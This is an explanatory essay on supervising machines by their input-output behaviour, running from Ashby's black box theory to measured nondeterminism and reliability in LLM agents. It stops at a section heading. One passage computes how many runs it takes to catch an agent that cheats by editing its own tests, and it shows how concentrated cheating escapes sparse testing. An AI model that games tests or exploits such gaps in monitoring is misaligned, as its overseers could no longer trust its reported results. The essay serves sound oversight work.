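# Human control of automated systems through predictable input-output behaviour

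## Judging a machine by its inputs and outputs

People control many machines whose inner workings they do not know. A driver turns the steering wheel and expects the car to follow, and a plant operator opens a valve and expects the flow to rise by a certain amount. Both rely on an input-output relation, which is the exact or statistical rule that links a system's inputs to its outputs. Neither looks at the internals, which are the parts, code, weights or hidden states that produce the output. Knowing the relation also lets them supervise the machine, because they can compare the actual output with the expected one and take a mismatch as a sign that something has changed, by accident or through interference. Operators supervise aircraft and chemical plants this way, and some now try to do the same with AI models. The theory behind the practice comes from cybernetics, the study of control and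 communication in machines and living things, where it has been called black box theory since the 1950s.

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) devoted a chapter to the theory of judging a machine by its inputs and outputs. He reports that the problem sometimes arose literally, as when a secret, sealed bomb-sight became defective and someone had to decide, without opening it, whether to send it back for repair or scrap it. An engineer in that position can only apply voltages to the input terminals and watch the output terminals. To tell which readings are abnormal, he needs a list of what a working bomb-sight does under each voltage. Such a list is a reference model, the written or computed account of normal behaviour against which an operator compares outputs.

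Ashby thought this situation was far more common than the example of a sealed box suggests. A child learns to ride a bicycle knowing only that pressing the pedals turns the wheels. The child can see every link between the pedals and the wheels, but not the forces that hold the metal together.

### From a record to a table of behaviour

Ashby starts with a box that might have fallen from a flying saucer and about which the experimenter knows nothing. The experimenter first chooses what to count as input and output. This choice is provisional, because any real object has an indefinite number of both. He then records the state of the inputs and outputs at a series of times, in a list Ashby calls a protocol. In his example, the experimenter does nothing at 11:18 and the box hums at 240 cycles a second. At 11:19 he pushes a switch and the note rises to 480. At 11:20 he accidentally presses a button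 and the box grows 20 degrees warmer. While nobody knows anything about the box, throwing a die to pick the next input is as defensible as any other method.

Once the record is long enough, the experimenter looks for regularities. Ashby's worked example has two possible inputs, α and β, and four possible outputs, f, g, h and j, recorded at seventeen successive moments, which gives sixteen transitions. The experimenter sorts these by the input and output at the time and notes the next output. The combination of α and f occurs three times and is always followed by f, while α and h also occur together three times and are always followed by j. No combination in the record is followed by two different outputs. Ashby calls such a set of transitions single-valued, and he uses this property to test whether the box behaves as a determinate machine.

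The output g turns up once, at the very start, and no input ever brings it back. Ashby calls a state of this kind inaccessible. The experimenter must either leave it out or find new inputs that lead to it. Leaving it out gives a complete table for the other three outputs, in which each cell holds the output that comes next:

| Input | Output now f | Output now h | Output now j |
|---|---|---|---|
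| α | f | j | f |
| β | h | h | f |

Anyone with this table can predict how the box will behave. If the dial shows h, an input of α moves it to j, a second α moves it to f, and it stays at f for as long as the input is α.

If the sorting had turned up a combination with two successors, the experimenter would have had two options, according to Ashby. He could take more variables into account, as a chemist does when a reaction looks erratic until he allows for traces of chloride. Or he could give up step-by-step prediction and check whether averages over long stretches of the record are regular. Engineers have since built a discipline, system identification, on fitting models to records of this kind.

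Ashby concludes from this procedure that everything anyone can learn about a box, given a choice of inputs and outputs, is "such as can be obtained by re-coding the protocol". The table above is a shorter way of writing the sixteen transitions, and no analysis can get more out of them. If an expert expected something else, the record takes precedence. The conclusion holds only for a given set of inputs and outputs, so an observer who attaches another instrument has, in Ashby's terms, a new box and a new record. Ashby is describing what an observer can learn before opening a machine, and he gives no reason against opening it.

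### How a fault shows

Suppose one cell of the table changes, so that an input of α with h showing now gives f instead of j. The operator does not know this and runs a check. The check starts from f, which the operator can always reach by giving α twice, and its eight inputs pass through every cell of the original table at least once.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
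| Input | β | β | α | α | α | β | α | β |
| Output by the table | h | h | j | f | f | h | j | f |
| Output of the altered machine | h | h | f | f | f | h | f | h |

The altered machine departs from the table at steps 3, 7 and 8. It matches the table at steps 4 to 6, so an operator who checked the dial only then would see nothing wrong. The departure at step 8 does not come from the altered cell. The machine responds correctly to β from its current state, but step 7 left it in the wrong state. An operator who leaves the input at α, or leaves it at β, can watch for a year without seeing any sign of the change, because the machine uses the altered cell only when it receives α while h is showing.

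In this small machine the eight inputs would expose a change to any of the six cells, because the dial shows the machine's whole state. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) points out that when a machine has hidden states, no finite set of tests can settle whether it matches its specification. If the longest test has *N* inputs, a faulty machine may behave correctly for *N* inputs and incorrectly after that. A tester therefore has to make an assumption, called a fault domain, about which faults might exist.

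Testers usually assume that the machine under test has no more than a certain number of states. The number of tests needed grows exponentially with the number of states allowed beyond those in the specification, and a single extra yes-or-no variable inside the machine can double the number of states. Edward Moore, who founded this line of work, illustrated the problem with combination locks, which do something unusual only after one particular sequence of inputs. With two possible inputs, there are 1,048,576 sequences of length twenty, and a tester would have to try them all to be sure of finding the one that opens such a lock. Vaandrager and Melse propose assuming instead that every state of the machine can be reached by a few arbitrary inputs from some state that a chosen set of ordinary scenarios reaches. They prove that two established methods of generating tests catch every fault in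 machines that meet this assumption, including machines with far more states than the methods' designers had in mind.

This assumption is reasonable for accidental faults, since a programming mistake will often appear within a step or two of normal use. It need not hold for sabotage, because a saboteur can make a change take effect only after a long sequence of inputs that no tester will happen to try, as with a combination lock.

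### What the outputs leave open

The record never fixes the internals, and Ashby gives two illustrations. Take an electrical network that should conduct only when two relays are both switched on. Two contacts in series will do it, and so will an indefinitely large number of other arrangements, as Claude Shannon had shown. The second illustration pairs a heavy wheel, turned through a spring and slowed by a trough of liquid, with a circuit made of an inductance, a resistance and a capacitance. With suitable values, both obey the same equation,

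*a* d²*z*/d*t*² + *b* d*z*/d*t* + *cz* = *w*,

where *w* is the input, *z* the output and *t* the time, and where *a*, *b* and *c* stand, in the wheel's case, for its inertia, the friction and the stiffness of the spring. Cover the middle of each apparatus, and no series of tests, however long, will tell an observer which is which.

This mostly helps someone who only wants to control the machine, because a mechanic can replace the wheel with the circuit and the operator need not learn anything new. But the operator can't tell from an unexpected output which part has failed, or from an expected one whether somebody has changed the parts. Ashby adds that a likeness between two systems may hold only over a limited range. Two mechanisms that have produced the same outputs for every input tried so far can differ on the next one. Operators therefore need to know the operating envelope, the range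 of inputs and states within which tests have established how the system behaves.

A hidden variable causes a different difficulty, as in the coin-operated turnstile that Vaandrager and Melse use as an example. Inserting a coin unlocks the turnstile but produces no visible response. Pushing the bar lets a person through only if it has been unlocked this way. An observer who records only pushes sees the same input give different results, so the turnstile fails the single-valued test. It passes if the observer also records whether anyone has inserted a coin since the last person went through.

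According to Ashby, when a determinate system is unpredictable because an observer can see only part of it, the observer may be able to restore predictability by taking the system's past into account. People then tend to say that the system has a memory, but in Ashby's view that word describes the observer's situation as much as the machine. He imagines a calculator that will print 1 or 2 depending on how a spot on its tape is magnetised, which depends on whether the operator closed a switch ten minutes earlier. An observer who can see the tape can predict the result from its present state, and one who cannot see it can predict equally well by knowing whether the switch was closed.

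The rule sets no limit on how far back the record has to go. For the calculator it is ten minutes, and for another of Ashby's examples, a dog that cringes at the sound of a car because one ran it over, it is six months. Ashby also built a device that illustrated the problem. The cyberneticist Stuart Umpleby, whose recollection is reproduced in the blog post *Anecdotes* (2013), described an aluminium box with two switches and two lights, in which pressing one of the switches changed the internal configuration. Umpleby said that Ashby himself spent many hours at his kitchen table trying to work out what it was doing. The story is second-hand and therefore weak evidence, but it is plausible because pressing a switch could change the rule the box followed. Such a machine can still be controllable. *Learning the Ashby Box* (Cretu, 2019) describes the construction of an elementary observer and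 controller for systems of this class.

### Determinism, stability, predictability and correctness

A machine can have any one of these four properties without the others, but people often fail to distinguish between them when discussing whether a machine is reliable.

Determinism means that the same input from the same starting state always gives the same output. For example, a gauge is deterministic if at every tick it multiplies its reading by ten and drops the whole number, so that 0.41592 becomes 0.1592 and then 0.592. But two readings that differ only in the fifth decimal place will differ in the first after four ticks, so an observer whose dial shows only three decimals cannot predict from the first reading what the dial will show by then.

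Behaviour is stable, in the sense used here, if small or irrelevant changes in input or conditions produce only small changes in output. Ashby uses the word slightly differently, to mean a system's return to its usual region after a disturbance, and he warns that it has no clear application until the speaker has named both the region and the disturbance. His advice holds for both senses. A kitchen scale whose last digit flickers and which reads 50 grams too high is stable under small changes of load, but it is neither determinate nor accurate, and a first-time user could not predict its reading.

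That last point follows from the definition of predictability as how well a given observer can say in advance what the system will do. Predictability therefore depends on both the system and the observer. A biased roulette wheel does not do the job of a fair one, the croupier cannot repeat a throw exactly, and a tiny difference in the throw changes the pocket where the ball lands. Yet a gambler who has logged ten thousand spins can forecast the share of reds over the next ten thousand quite well. Whether such a forecast is useful depends on the task. Umpleby asked, in the same recollection, whether anyone would want a car that turned left only 95 per cent of the time when the driver steered left. The driver would still crash, even though the car's long-run average could be forecast easily.

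An output is correct if it is what people want or what a specification demands. A route planner that picks at random among equally fast routes is correct every time, but users cannot predict which route it will give. The same request can produce different routes on different days, and moving the destination one street over may change the route entirely.

A system can be predictable and still be wrong. If a clock is always exactly five minutes slow, for example, its owner can allow for the error and still catch trains. Ashby's table records what a machine does, not what it should do. If an engineer draws up the reference model from a machine that is already defective, the table will record the defect as normal behaviour, and later comparisons will not reveal it. Someone has to compare the table itself with an independent standard to find such an error, because comparing outputs with the table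 only detects changes in the machine's behaviour.

### Fault, tampering and drift

Ashby also separates two meanings of "change". A machine goes from state to state all the time, and that is simply its behaviour. Its way of behaving changes when a different table starts to govern those moves. For example, a dial that goes from h to j has made a harmless change of state, but if h under α starts leading to f, the table has changed.

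A fault is an unintended change in a system that makes it behave differently from its reference model. Tampering is a deliberate, unauthorised change to a system, its inputs or the readings shown to its operator. The altered cell in the worked example could be either one. A worn contact and a saboteur can produce the same eight outputs, and the engineer cannot tell from those outputs whether the change was intended or authorised. Tampering can also leave the input-output relation unchanged. A transmitter hidden in the bomb-sight would leak secret information without changing any voltage at the terminals, and the engineer would find it only if he counted radio emissions among the outputs.

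Ordinary drift is the slow change that operators expect from wear, ageing or a shift in the surroundings. It becomes a fault once the behaviour leaves the range that the reference model allows. Drift can be hard to see. Suppose the spring in Ashby's wheel weakens over the years. Setting the input dial to a position *u* twists the wheel with a force *cu*, so the equation becomes *a* d²*z*/d*t*² + *b* d*z*/d*t* + *cz* = *cu*. When the wheel has come to rest, the first two terms vanish and *z* equals *u* whatever the stiffness *c*. The weakening affects only how the wheel moves before it settles, so an operator who reads the output only after that will find it correct until the spring breaks.

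### What the strategy needs

An operator using this approach reasons that if an unchanged machine would give a particular output for this input and state, a different output means the machine has changed. To draw that conclusion, the operator must know how the output depends on the input and state, including any past events that affect it. If the relation is statistical, the operator can infer only a probability that the machine has changed. For example, someone who makes a hundred checks a day on a sound machine will see a one-in-a-hundred reading about once a day.

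The input and output readings must also be trustworthy. A broken sensor can produce a mismatch when the machine is working properly, and an attacker who controls the display can hide a real fault. Even when the readings are accurate, the cause of a mismatch may be something nobody was recording, like the chemist's chloride. A mismatch therefore shows that the machine, the readings or the unrecorded conditions have changed, and the operator still has to find out which.

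An output that matches the table does not prove that the machine is unchanged. If the machine's response to α while h is showing has changed, an operator who never gives α at that point will not notice. To conclude from matching outputs that a part is unchanged, the operator needs inputs that exercise that part. Ordinary use exercises everyday functions but seldom an emergency valve or a backup mode, which may sit idle for years, so someone has to test those deliberately.

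Controlling a machine takes more than knowing how it behaves. Someone must be able to act before the harm is done, and the machine must still respond. Ashby's most drastic example of an inaccessible state is an enemy mine that explodes while an expert is examining it. The departure from expected behaviour is obvious, but no input can return the mine to its earlier state. The altered machine in the worked example has a milder version of this defect. Its only route to j ran through the cell that changed, so after the fault no sequence of inputs can produce j again. If j was the safe position, the operator who discovers the fault from the mismatch at step 3 can no longer reach it and will need another way to stop the machine, such as a switch that cuts its power.

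## Testing whether behaviour is stable enough to predict

An unexpected output suggests a problem only if a properly working machine would have produced the expected one. Some machines vary so much from one occasion to the next that their operators see mismatches every day and learn nothing from them. Before relying on a reference model, people therefore need to test how consistently the machine behaves, and in what circumstances.

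### A test procedure

To test a pump that doses chlorine into drinking water, the tester first gives it the same setting many times from the same starting state and measures the volume it delivers each time. The spread of the readings reflects variation in both the pump and the measuring instrument, and it limits how small a departure an alarm can later detect.

She then changes things that should make no difference, such as which of two control panels sends the command. If the dose changes with the panel, the panel is an input that nobody had listed. Next she varies operating conditions, such as water temperature and supply pressure, over the full range she expects in service. She also varies them together, because a pump that works with cold water and works at low pressure may still stall when the two are combined. The conditions she has tested become the operating envelope.

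The results usually show that the pump is predictable in some respects but not others. It may deliver the same volume each hour to within 1 per cent even though single strokes vary by 10 per cent. An operator can then treat a 3 per cent change in the hourly volume as a warning, but has to ignore a single weak stroke. The tester should record which output the operator can predict, how accurately, how far ahead and under what conditions.

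Repeating an input is harder with an AI agent, a system in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with tools such as a web browser or a database. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) traces where variation enters such a system. Some of it comes from the random numbers that many models use to choose their words, and a tester can remove that part by fixing the seed that starts the random sequence. Web pages can still change and databases can still time out, so the paper suggests freezing the retrieved documents, the agent's memory and its list of tools, and replaying recorded tool results. This shows whether the agent behaves the same way each time under constant conditions. To learn how it will behave in service, the tester has to let those conditions vary again.

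### Sensitivity and the prediction horizon

Mathematicians express the largest effect that a small change of input can have as a Lipschitz bound. A system that turns an input *x* into an output *f*(*x*) has a Lipschitz constant *L* if

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)| ≤ *L* |*x* − *y*|

for every pair of inputs *x* and *y* in the operating envelope. If *L* for a valve is 2 litres a minute per degree of turn, an operator who misjudges its position by half a degree will get the flow wrong by at most 1 litre a minute.

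A tester cannot establish *L* from measurements alone. The largest ratio of output change to input change she measures is only a lower bound on *L*, because the output may change more steeply somewhere between two inputs she tried. To rule that out, she needs some knowledge of the internals, for example that the valve's plug has no sharp edges.

Some systems have no finite *L*. A thermostat that switches the heating on below 20 degrees turns it from off to fully on when the temperature falls from 20.001 to 19.999, but does nothing when it falls from 25 to 22. Its behaviour is easy to predict except close to the switching point, where the operator would need a more precise thermometer.

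Sensitivity matters more when a system's present state determines its next one, because each error then feeds into the following step. If every step multiplies a small error by 1.1, fifty steps multiply it by 117. In a chaotic system small errors grow like this on average, even though the state itself stays within bounds. After a time *t*, an initial error δ₀ has grown to roughly

δ(*t*) = δ₀ e^(λ*t*),

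where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate of growth. A prediction stops being useful when the error reaches the tolerance Δ, the largest error the task allows. Solving for *t* gives the prediction horizon:

*t* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

Suppose λ is 0.5 per second, the operator knows the starting state to within 0.001, and the task tolerates an error of 0.1. The ratio of tolerance to initial error is 100, and dividing its natural logarithm, 4.6, by λ gives a horizon of 9.2 seconds. If the operator buys an instrument ten times as accurate, the horizon rises by only 4.6 seconds, to 13.8, and another tenfold improvement adds the same amount. Measuring more often is usually cheaper. If the operator reads the state every two seconds, the error grows by a factor of only 2.7 between readings.

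The same formula covers the gauge that multiplies its reading by ten at every tick, with λ equal to ln 10 per tick.

A tester can estimate λ by starting a system twice from nearly the same state and plotting the logarithm of the difference between the two runs against time. The slope of the line is λ. She should repeat this from several states, because λ is an average and errors grow faster in some regions than in others. Beyond the horizon, she may still be able to forecast averages, as the gambler can with a long record of a biased roulette wheel.

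### Inputs chosen to cause a failure

Random variations of an input can miss the points where a system is most sensitive. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for small changes to photographs that would alter how an image classifier labelled them, and found changes too slight for a person to see. In an example from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), a classifier labelled a photograph as a panda with 58 per cent confidence. After a faint pattern had shifted every pixel slightly, it labelled the picture as a gibbon with 99 per cent confidence. Random noise of the same strength rarely changes the label, so a tester who had added only random noise would have thought the classifier stable.

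Defences have since reduced the problem but not removed it. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues trained a classifier that correctly identified about 74 per cent of attacked images from a standard set of small photographs, compared with about 90 per cent for people. Language models are similarly vulnerable to text written to make them fail. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences with methods adapted to each one, and broke most of them in over 90 per cent of attempts. An operator can therefore use ordinary tests to predict behaviour under ordinary inputs, but needs separate tests by someone trying to cause a failure if an adversary can choose the input.

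### Why a language model gives different answers to the same prompt

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of token is, and at temperature zero the software always takes the token with the highest score. The same prompt should then produce the same text every time, but in practice it often does not.

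Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) traces the cause, which starts with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds the first 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the result.

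Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because thousands of calculations run in parallel on a graphics chip and finish in an unpredictable sequence. He tested this by running the same matrix multiplication a thousand times on one, and got exactly the same result each time. The order varies because a server groups many users' requests into a batch to save time, and its software splits up the sums differently depending on how many requests are in the batch. The server therefore adds the numbers for a user's prompt in a different order when it is busy than when it is quiet.

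The server is deterministic if its input is taken to be the whole batch, but not for a single user, whose record leaves out the other people's requests. Ashby's chemist likewise got inconsistent results until he allowed for the traces of chloride.

To see how much this matters, He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, a thousand times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different responses, and the most common appeared 78 times. All thousand responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first diverged at the 103rd token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 gave it as New York City.

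A difference of one token spreads because the model uses each token it writes as input for the next. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in changing batches. The outputs often matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but after it they rarely had the same token at the same position. The tiny rounding error had no visible effect until two tokens had nearly equal scores, when it could change which one the model chose. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured token probabilities in four models and found that those between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably between runs, while those close to 0 or 1 shifted much less. Prompts with nearly tied answers are therefore the most likely to give different texts from run to run.

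A model's wording can change without changing its answer. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, gave a model 1,319 school mathematics problems under three levels of server load. Its text changed on 790 of them, but its final answer changed on only 33. Accuracy stayed between 93.7 and 94.0 per cent, so tracking only the average would not have revealed these changes. Long chains of reasoning are more sensitive to running conditions. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models on twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, changing nothing else. One small reasoning model's accuracy on a set of hard competition problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the twelve. The variation on that set disappeared when the calculations used 32 bits per number instead of 16.

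### Making the model repeat itself, and what that costs

He's remedy was to rewrite the parts of the program that add numbers up, known as kernels, so that they always add in the same order whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels, all thousand texts about Feynman were identical. The new kernels were slower, though He had made little effort to optimise them. A job of a thousand requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the new kernels, and 42 after some improvement.

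Engineers soon built versions of this method into vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models. Gond and colleagues found that it could slow down a shared server. Eleven ordinary requests together produced 931 tokens a second, but if one of the eleven needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and output dropped to about 415. Their alternative lets the model write at full speed, then recalculates the recent tokens in blocks of fixed size and goes back to the last matching token if it finds a difference. For more than half of requests, it never had to go back.

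Other designs try to avoid special kernels or reduce their overhead. *CoRun* (2026) pads the batches so that the calculation always has the same shape, and *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the batch size and shape for the runs being compared. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels already add numbers in a constant order, and that outputs vary when the server switches between kernels according to load. Fixing the few values that control the switching kept the delay per token at 1.04 to 1.17 times normal, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang. Repeatability no longer adds much delay, at least for those who run their own servers. Customers of a commercial service usually can't choose how it batches their requests.

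Whether a system counts as deterministic still depends on what the tester varied. Xin and colleagues found that the built-in modes gave identical results when they changed the neighbouring requests, the position in the batch and the reuse of stored work. *Vosti* (2026) reports mismatches in both modes in tests that also changed how the server splits a long prompt. However, Xin and colleagues also found that in SGLang's mode, texts produced with a fixed seed changed whenever a neighbouring request used a different method of choosing tokens. A supplier's statement that a system is deterministic is therefore incomplete unless it lists the conditions it covers.

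### Repeated and rephrased tasks

A deterministic model can still change its answer when someone rephrases a request, because the new wording is a different input even if it means the same to a reader. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give the example of a travel agent program that books correctly when a customer asks to leave on Friday morning but picks the wrong date when a colleague writes "Friday AM". If that program were deterministic, it would make this mistake every time it received the second request, and repeating the first request would never reveal it.

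Rabanser and colleagues measured both kinds of variation in agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent acts for an airline, talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues kept the other 26. They ran every task five times, at temperature zero where the model supported that setting.

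Their score for outcome consistency asks whether an agent that succeeds at a task once succeeds every time. If *p* is the share of the runs of a task that succeed, the variance of the outcomes is *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 0.25. Dividing by 0.25 and subtracting from 1 gives

1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*) = (2*p* − 1)²,

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five has *p* = 0.8 and scores 0.36 on that task. One that fails all five times scores 1, because it is perfectly consistent. With five runs, only three scores are possible:

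| Successes in five runs | Score | Probability if each run is a coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 | 2/32 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.36 | 10/32 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.04 | 20/32 |

An agent that succeeds or fails at random, like a coin flip, has no consistency but would still average 0.2 over many tasks. Using only five runs also inflates the scores of agents in the middle of the range. An agent with a true success rate of 80 per cent on every task would average 0.49 instead of 0.36, because it would succeed in all five runs on some tasks by chance.

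Two more measures compare the actions an agent takes in different runs. The first compares how often each type of action occurs, and the second compares the order of the actions by counting the edits needed to turn one sequence into another. If an agent looks up a booking, checks the policy and issues a refund in one run, but swaps the first two steps in the next, it scores 1 on the first measure and 0.33 on the second. The last measure of consistency is how much the cost and running time vary between runs.

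Rabanser and colleagues measured robustness by dividing an agent's accuracy under altered conditions by its normal accuracy and capping the result at 1. A fall in accuracy from 80 to 60 per cent therefore scores 0.75. They made tools fail 20 per cent of the time, changed date formats and the names of data fields, and had another model reword each instruction in five ways, with typing errors and abbreviations like those of real users. Because the ratio compares averages, an agent that started passing as many tasks as it started failing after the rewording would score 1, even if many of its individual answers had changed.

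They use "predictability" in a narrower sense than the one used for machines in general. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was on a scale from 0 to 100. Calibration measures whether tasks with a stated confidence of 80 per cent succeed about 80 per cent of the time. Discrimination measures whether successful tasks get higher ratings than failed ones. The Brier score, their overall measure, combines the two by averaging the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Since the agent gives its rating after the work, an operator can use it to decide which results to check, but not to predict what the agent will do.

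### What the agents did

Consistency was low for all the models. Many agents could solve a task but did not solve it consistently. An agent with an 80 per cent chance of success on a task will almost always succeed at least once in five attempts, but will succeed in all five only about a third of the time. The agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order, and on GAIA their costs also varied widely.

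Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones from the same period. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways of solving a problem and so uses different ones on different runs. Models trained to reason at length were generally more reliable than others, though their reliability had improved less than their accuracy. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability rose a little on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

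Most agents coped well with broken tools and changed formats. Their response to reworded instructions varied much more between models, which is odd, since a typing error seems a smaller disturbance than a failed database. Rewording had a greater effect on GAIA than on τ-bench. An airline agent in τ-bench has only a few valid ways to handle a request, whereas an agent that reads a GAIA question slightly differently may start a different search. The servers were not deterministic, so some individual results would have changed anyway, but chance alone should not lower a model's average accuracy.

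Calibration improved clearly in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. These models could estimate their overall success rate but were no better than older ones at telling which tasks they had failed. Such confidence ratings give little help to an operator who wants to check only the doubtful results. Errors in the test can also distort these figures. Rabanser and colleagues found noticeably better calibration on the corrected set of airline tasks than on the full set, because a wrong answer key makes an agent that solved the task look overconfident.

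The study covers two sets of tasks and uses one supporting program for each, so other programs might give different results. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of measures is partly subjective. They also warn that testing at temperature zero may make agents look more consistent than they would be in use, where a higher temperature sometimes gives better accuracy. They did not test the agents against deliberate attacks. The newest model tested dates from May 2026, and the results may not hold for later models.

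Some people object to scoring consistency because users sometimes want variation. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every day would score perfectly but be useless. Gond and colleagues make a similar point about creative writing, and designed their system so that users can ask for repeatable output only when they need it. Rabanser and colleagues accept the objection and advise users to leave out any measure that does not fit their purpose. A person controlling a brainstorming tool can still predict other things about it, such as that it will return ten ideas in plain text and never send an email.

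### How much testing a prediction needs

Five successes in five runs are weak evidence that the sixth will succeed. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95 per cent confidence, after *n* runs without a failure. For large *n* this is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A hundred runs without a failure bound the failure rate at about 3 per cent, and three thousand at about 0.1 per cent. Five runs are too few for the approximation, but the exact formula gives 45 per cent, so an agent with a perfect score on a task in the study by Rabanser and colleagues might still fail it nearly half the time.

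The rule works only if the test runs resemble the runs in service and the tester recognises every failure. If the system is deterministic, repeating one input a thousand times counts as only one test, because the other 999 results will be the same as the first. The *n* in the formula then has to count different inputs, drawn at random from those the system will receive in service.

For very rare failures, it becomes impossible to run enough tests. Aviation authorities aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, supporting that figure from flight experience alone would take three billion hours without a catastrophic failure. Flying day and night, a single aircraft would need 342,000 years to reach that total, and a fleet of ten thousand would need 34 years.

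In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini examined how much confidence failure-free operation can justify. Suppose an engineer starts with no idea of the failure rate, treats all rates as equally likely, and then sees *t*₀ hours of operation without a failure. The chance that the system will survive a further *t* hours is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). A year without a failure therefore gives only an even chance of another, and a 95 per cent chance requires nineteen years without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini also considered evidence from good engineering practice, models of the software's structure and experience with earlier products. They concluded that each adds some confidence, but that all of them together fall well short of what the most critical systems require.

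The same arithmetic applies to misbehaviour by AI agents. Suppose an agent cheats in 0.8 per cent of its runs, for instance by editing the test that checks its work. A tester needs ln 0.05 / ln 0.992 runs, or about 373, to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it cheat at least once. A tester who ran it 100 times would have a 45 per cent chance of seeing no cheating.

These calculations use the same rate for every run, but the rate can differ greatly between tasks. If the tester ran 25 different scenarios equally often, an average rate of 0.8 per cent could mean that the agent cheats in 20 per cent of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. A company whose work resembled that one scenario would probably see the agent cheat within 14 runs, while a company whose work resembled the others could use it for years without seeing it cheat. Testers therefore need to run each type of task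 enough times to estimate its rate separately.

Test results can also go out of date. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a defined range of operating conditions and evidence, and that the evidence expires when the model, its stored documents or its tools change. A company that has tested an agent over 373 runs and then updates its model has to start the runs again.

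## Modelling normal behaviour and setting an alarm

Once tests have shown how much a machine's behaviour varies, its operator needs a reference model that gives the expected output for each input, and a rule for how large a mismatch should raise an alarm. A small water heater can serve as an example. Let *y* be the water's temperature in degrees above the room, *u* the heater's setting and *k* the number of the sample, with one sample a minute. When the heater works properly,

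*y*(*k*+1) = 0.9*y*(*k*) + 0.5*u*(*k*) + *w*(*k*).

Each minute, the water keeps 90 per cent of its warmth above room temperature, and each unit of the setting adds half a degree. The last term, *w*, is process noise, which represents small random disturbances such as draughts and has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees. The thermometer measures *y* exactly. At a constant setting of 2, the water settles at about 10 degrees above room temperature, where it gains and loses 1 degree a minute.

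### Where a reference model comes from

A written specification might require the water to settle between 9 and 11 degrees at a setting of 2. Because it need not be based on how the finished machine behaves, it can reveal a defect that was there from the first day. But specifications are often loose. A heater that had lost 5 per cent of its power would still meet this one, which also sets no limit on how long the water may take to warm up.

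An engineer who knows the volume of water, the insulation and the heater's power can derive the equation from physics. A physical model can predict behaviour under untested conditions, and its numbers correspond to real parts. But building one requires knowledge of the internals that an operator often lacks.

Stored test cases are easier to obtain. The operator records inputs and outputs while the machine is working well, then replays the inputs later and compares the new outputs with the recorded ones. Ashby's table is a complete set of such cases for a very small machine. For a larger one, the stored cases cover only a fraction of the possible inputs, and each is valid only if the machine starts from the same state as before. When the maker improves the machine, someone has to decide which old outputs still count as correct.

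System identification fits an equation to recorded data. In *Nonlinear System Identification*, Schoukens and Ljung (2019) divide the work into collecting the data, choosing a set of candidate models, finding the one that fits best and validating it. For the heater, the candidates could be all equations of the form *y*(*k*+1) = *ay*(*k*) + *bu*(*k*). The engineer picks the *a* and *b* that minimise the sum of squared differences between predicted and measured temperatures. She then checks the model on new data that cover the conditions in which she intends to use it.

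The choice of candidates matters because a few points are enough to determine a straight line or a flat plane, but not a curved surface. Schoukens and Ljung therefore advise against using a nonlinear model outside the range of its data unless physical knowledge supports it. In their example, the resonance frequency of a fighter aircraft's wing changed when engineers shook it harder, because of friction and gaps in the bolted joint between the wing and a missile. A model fitted only to gentle shaking would have given the wrong frequency for hard shaking.

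### Data that reveal the dynamics

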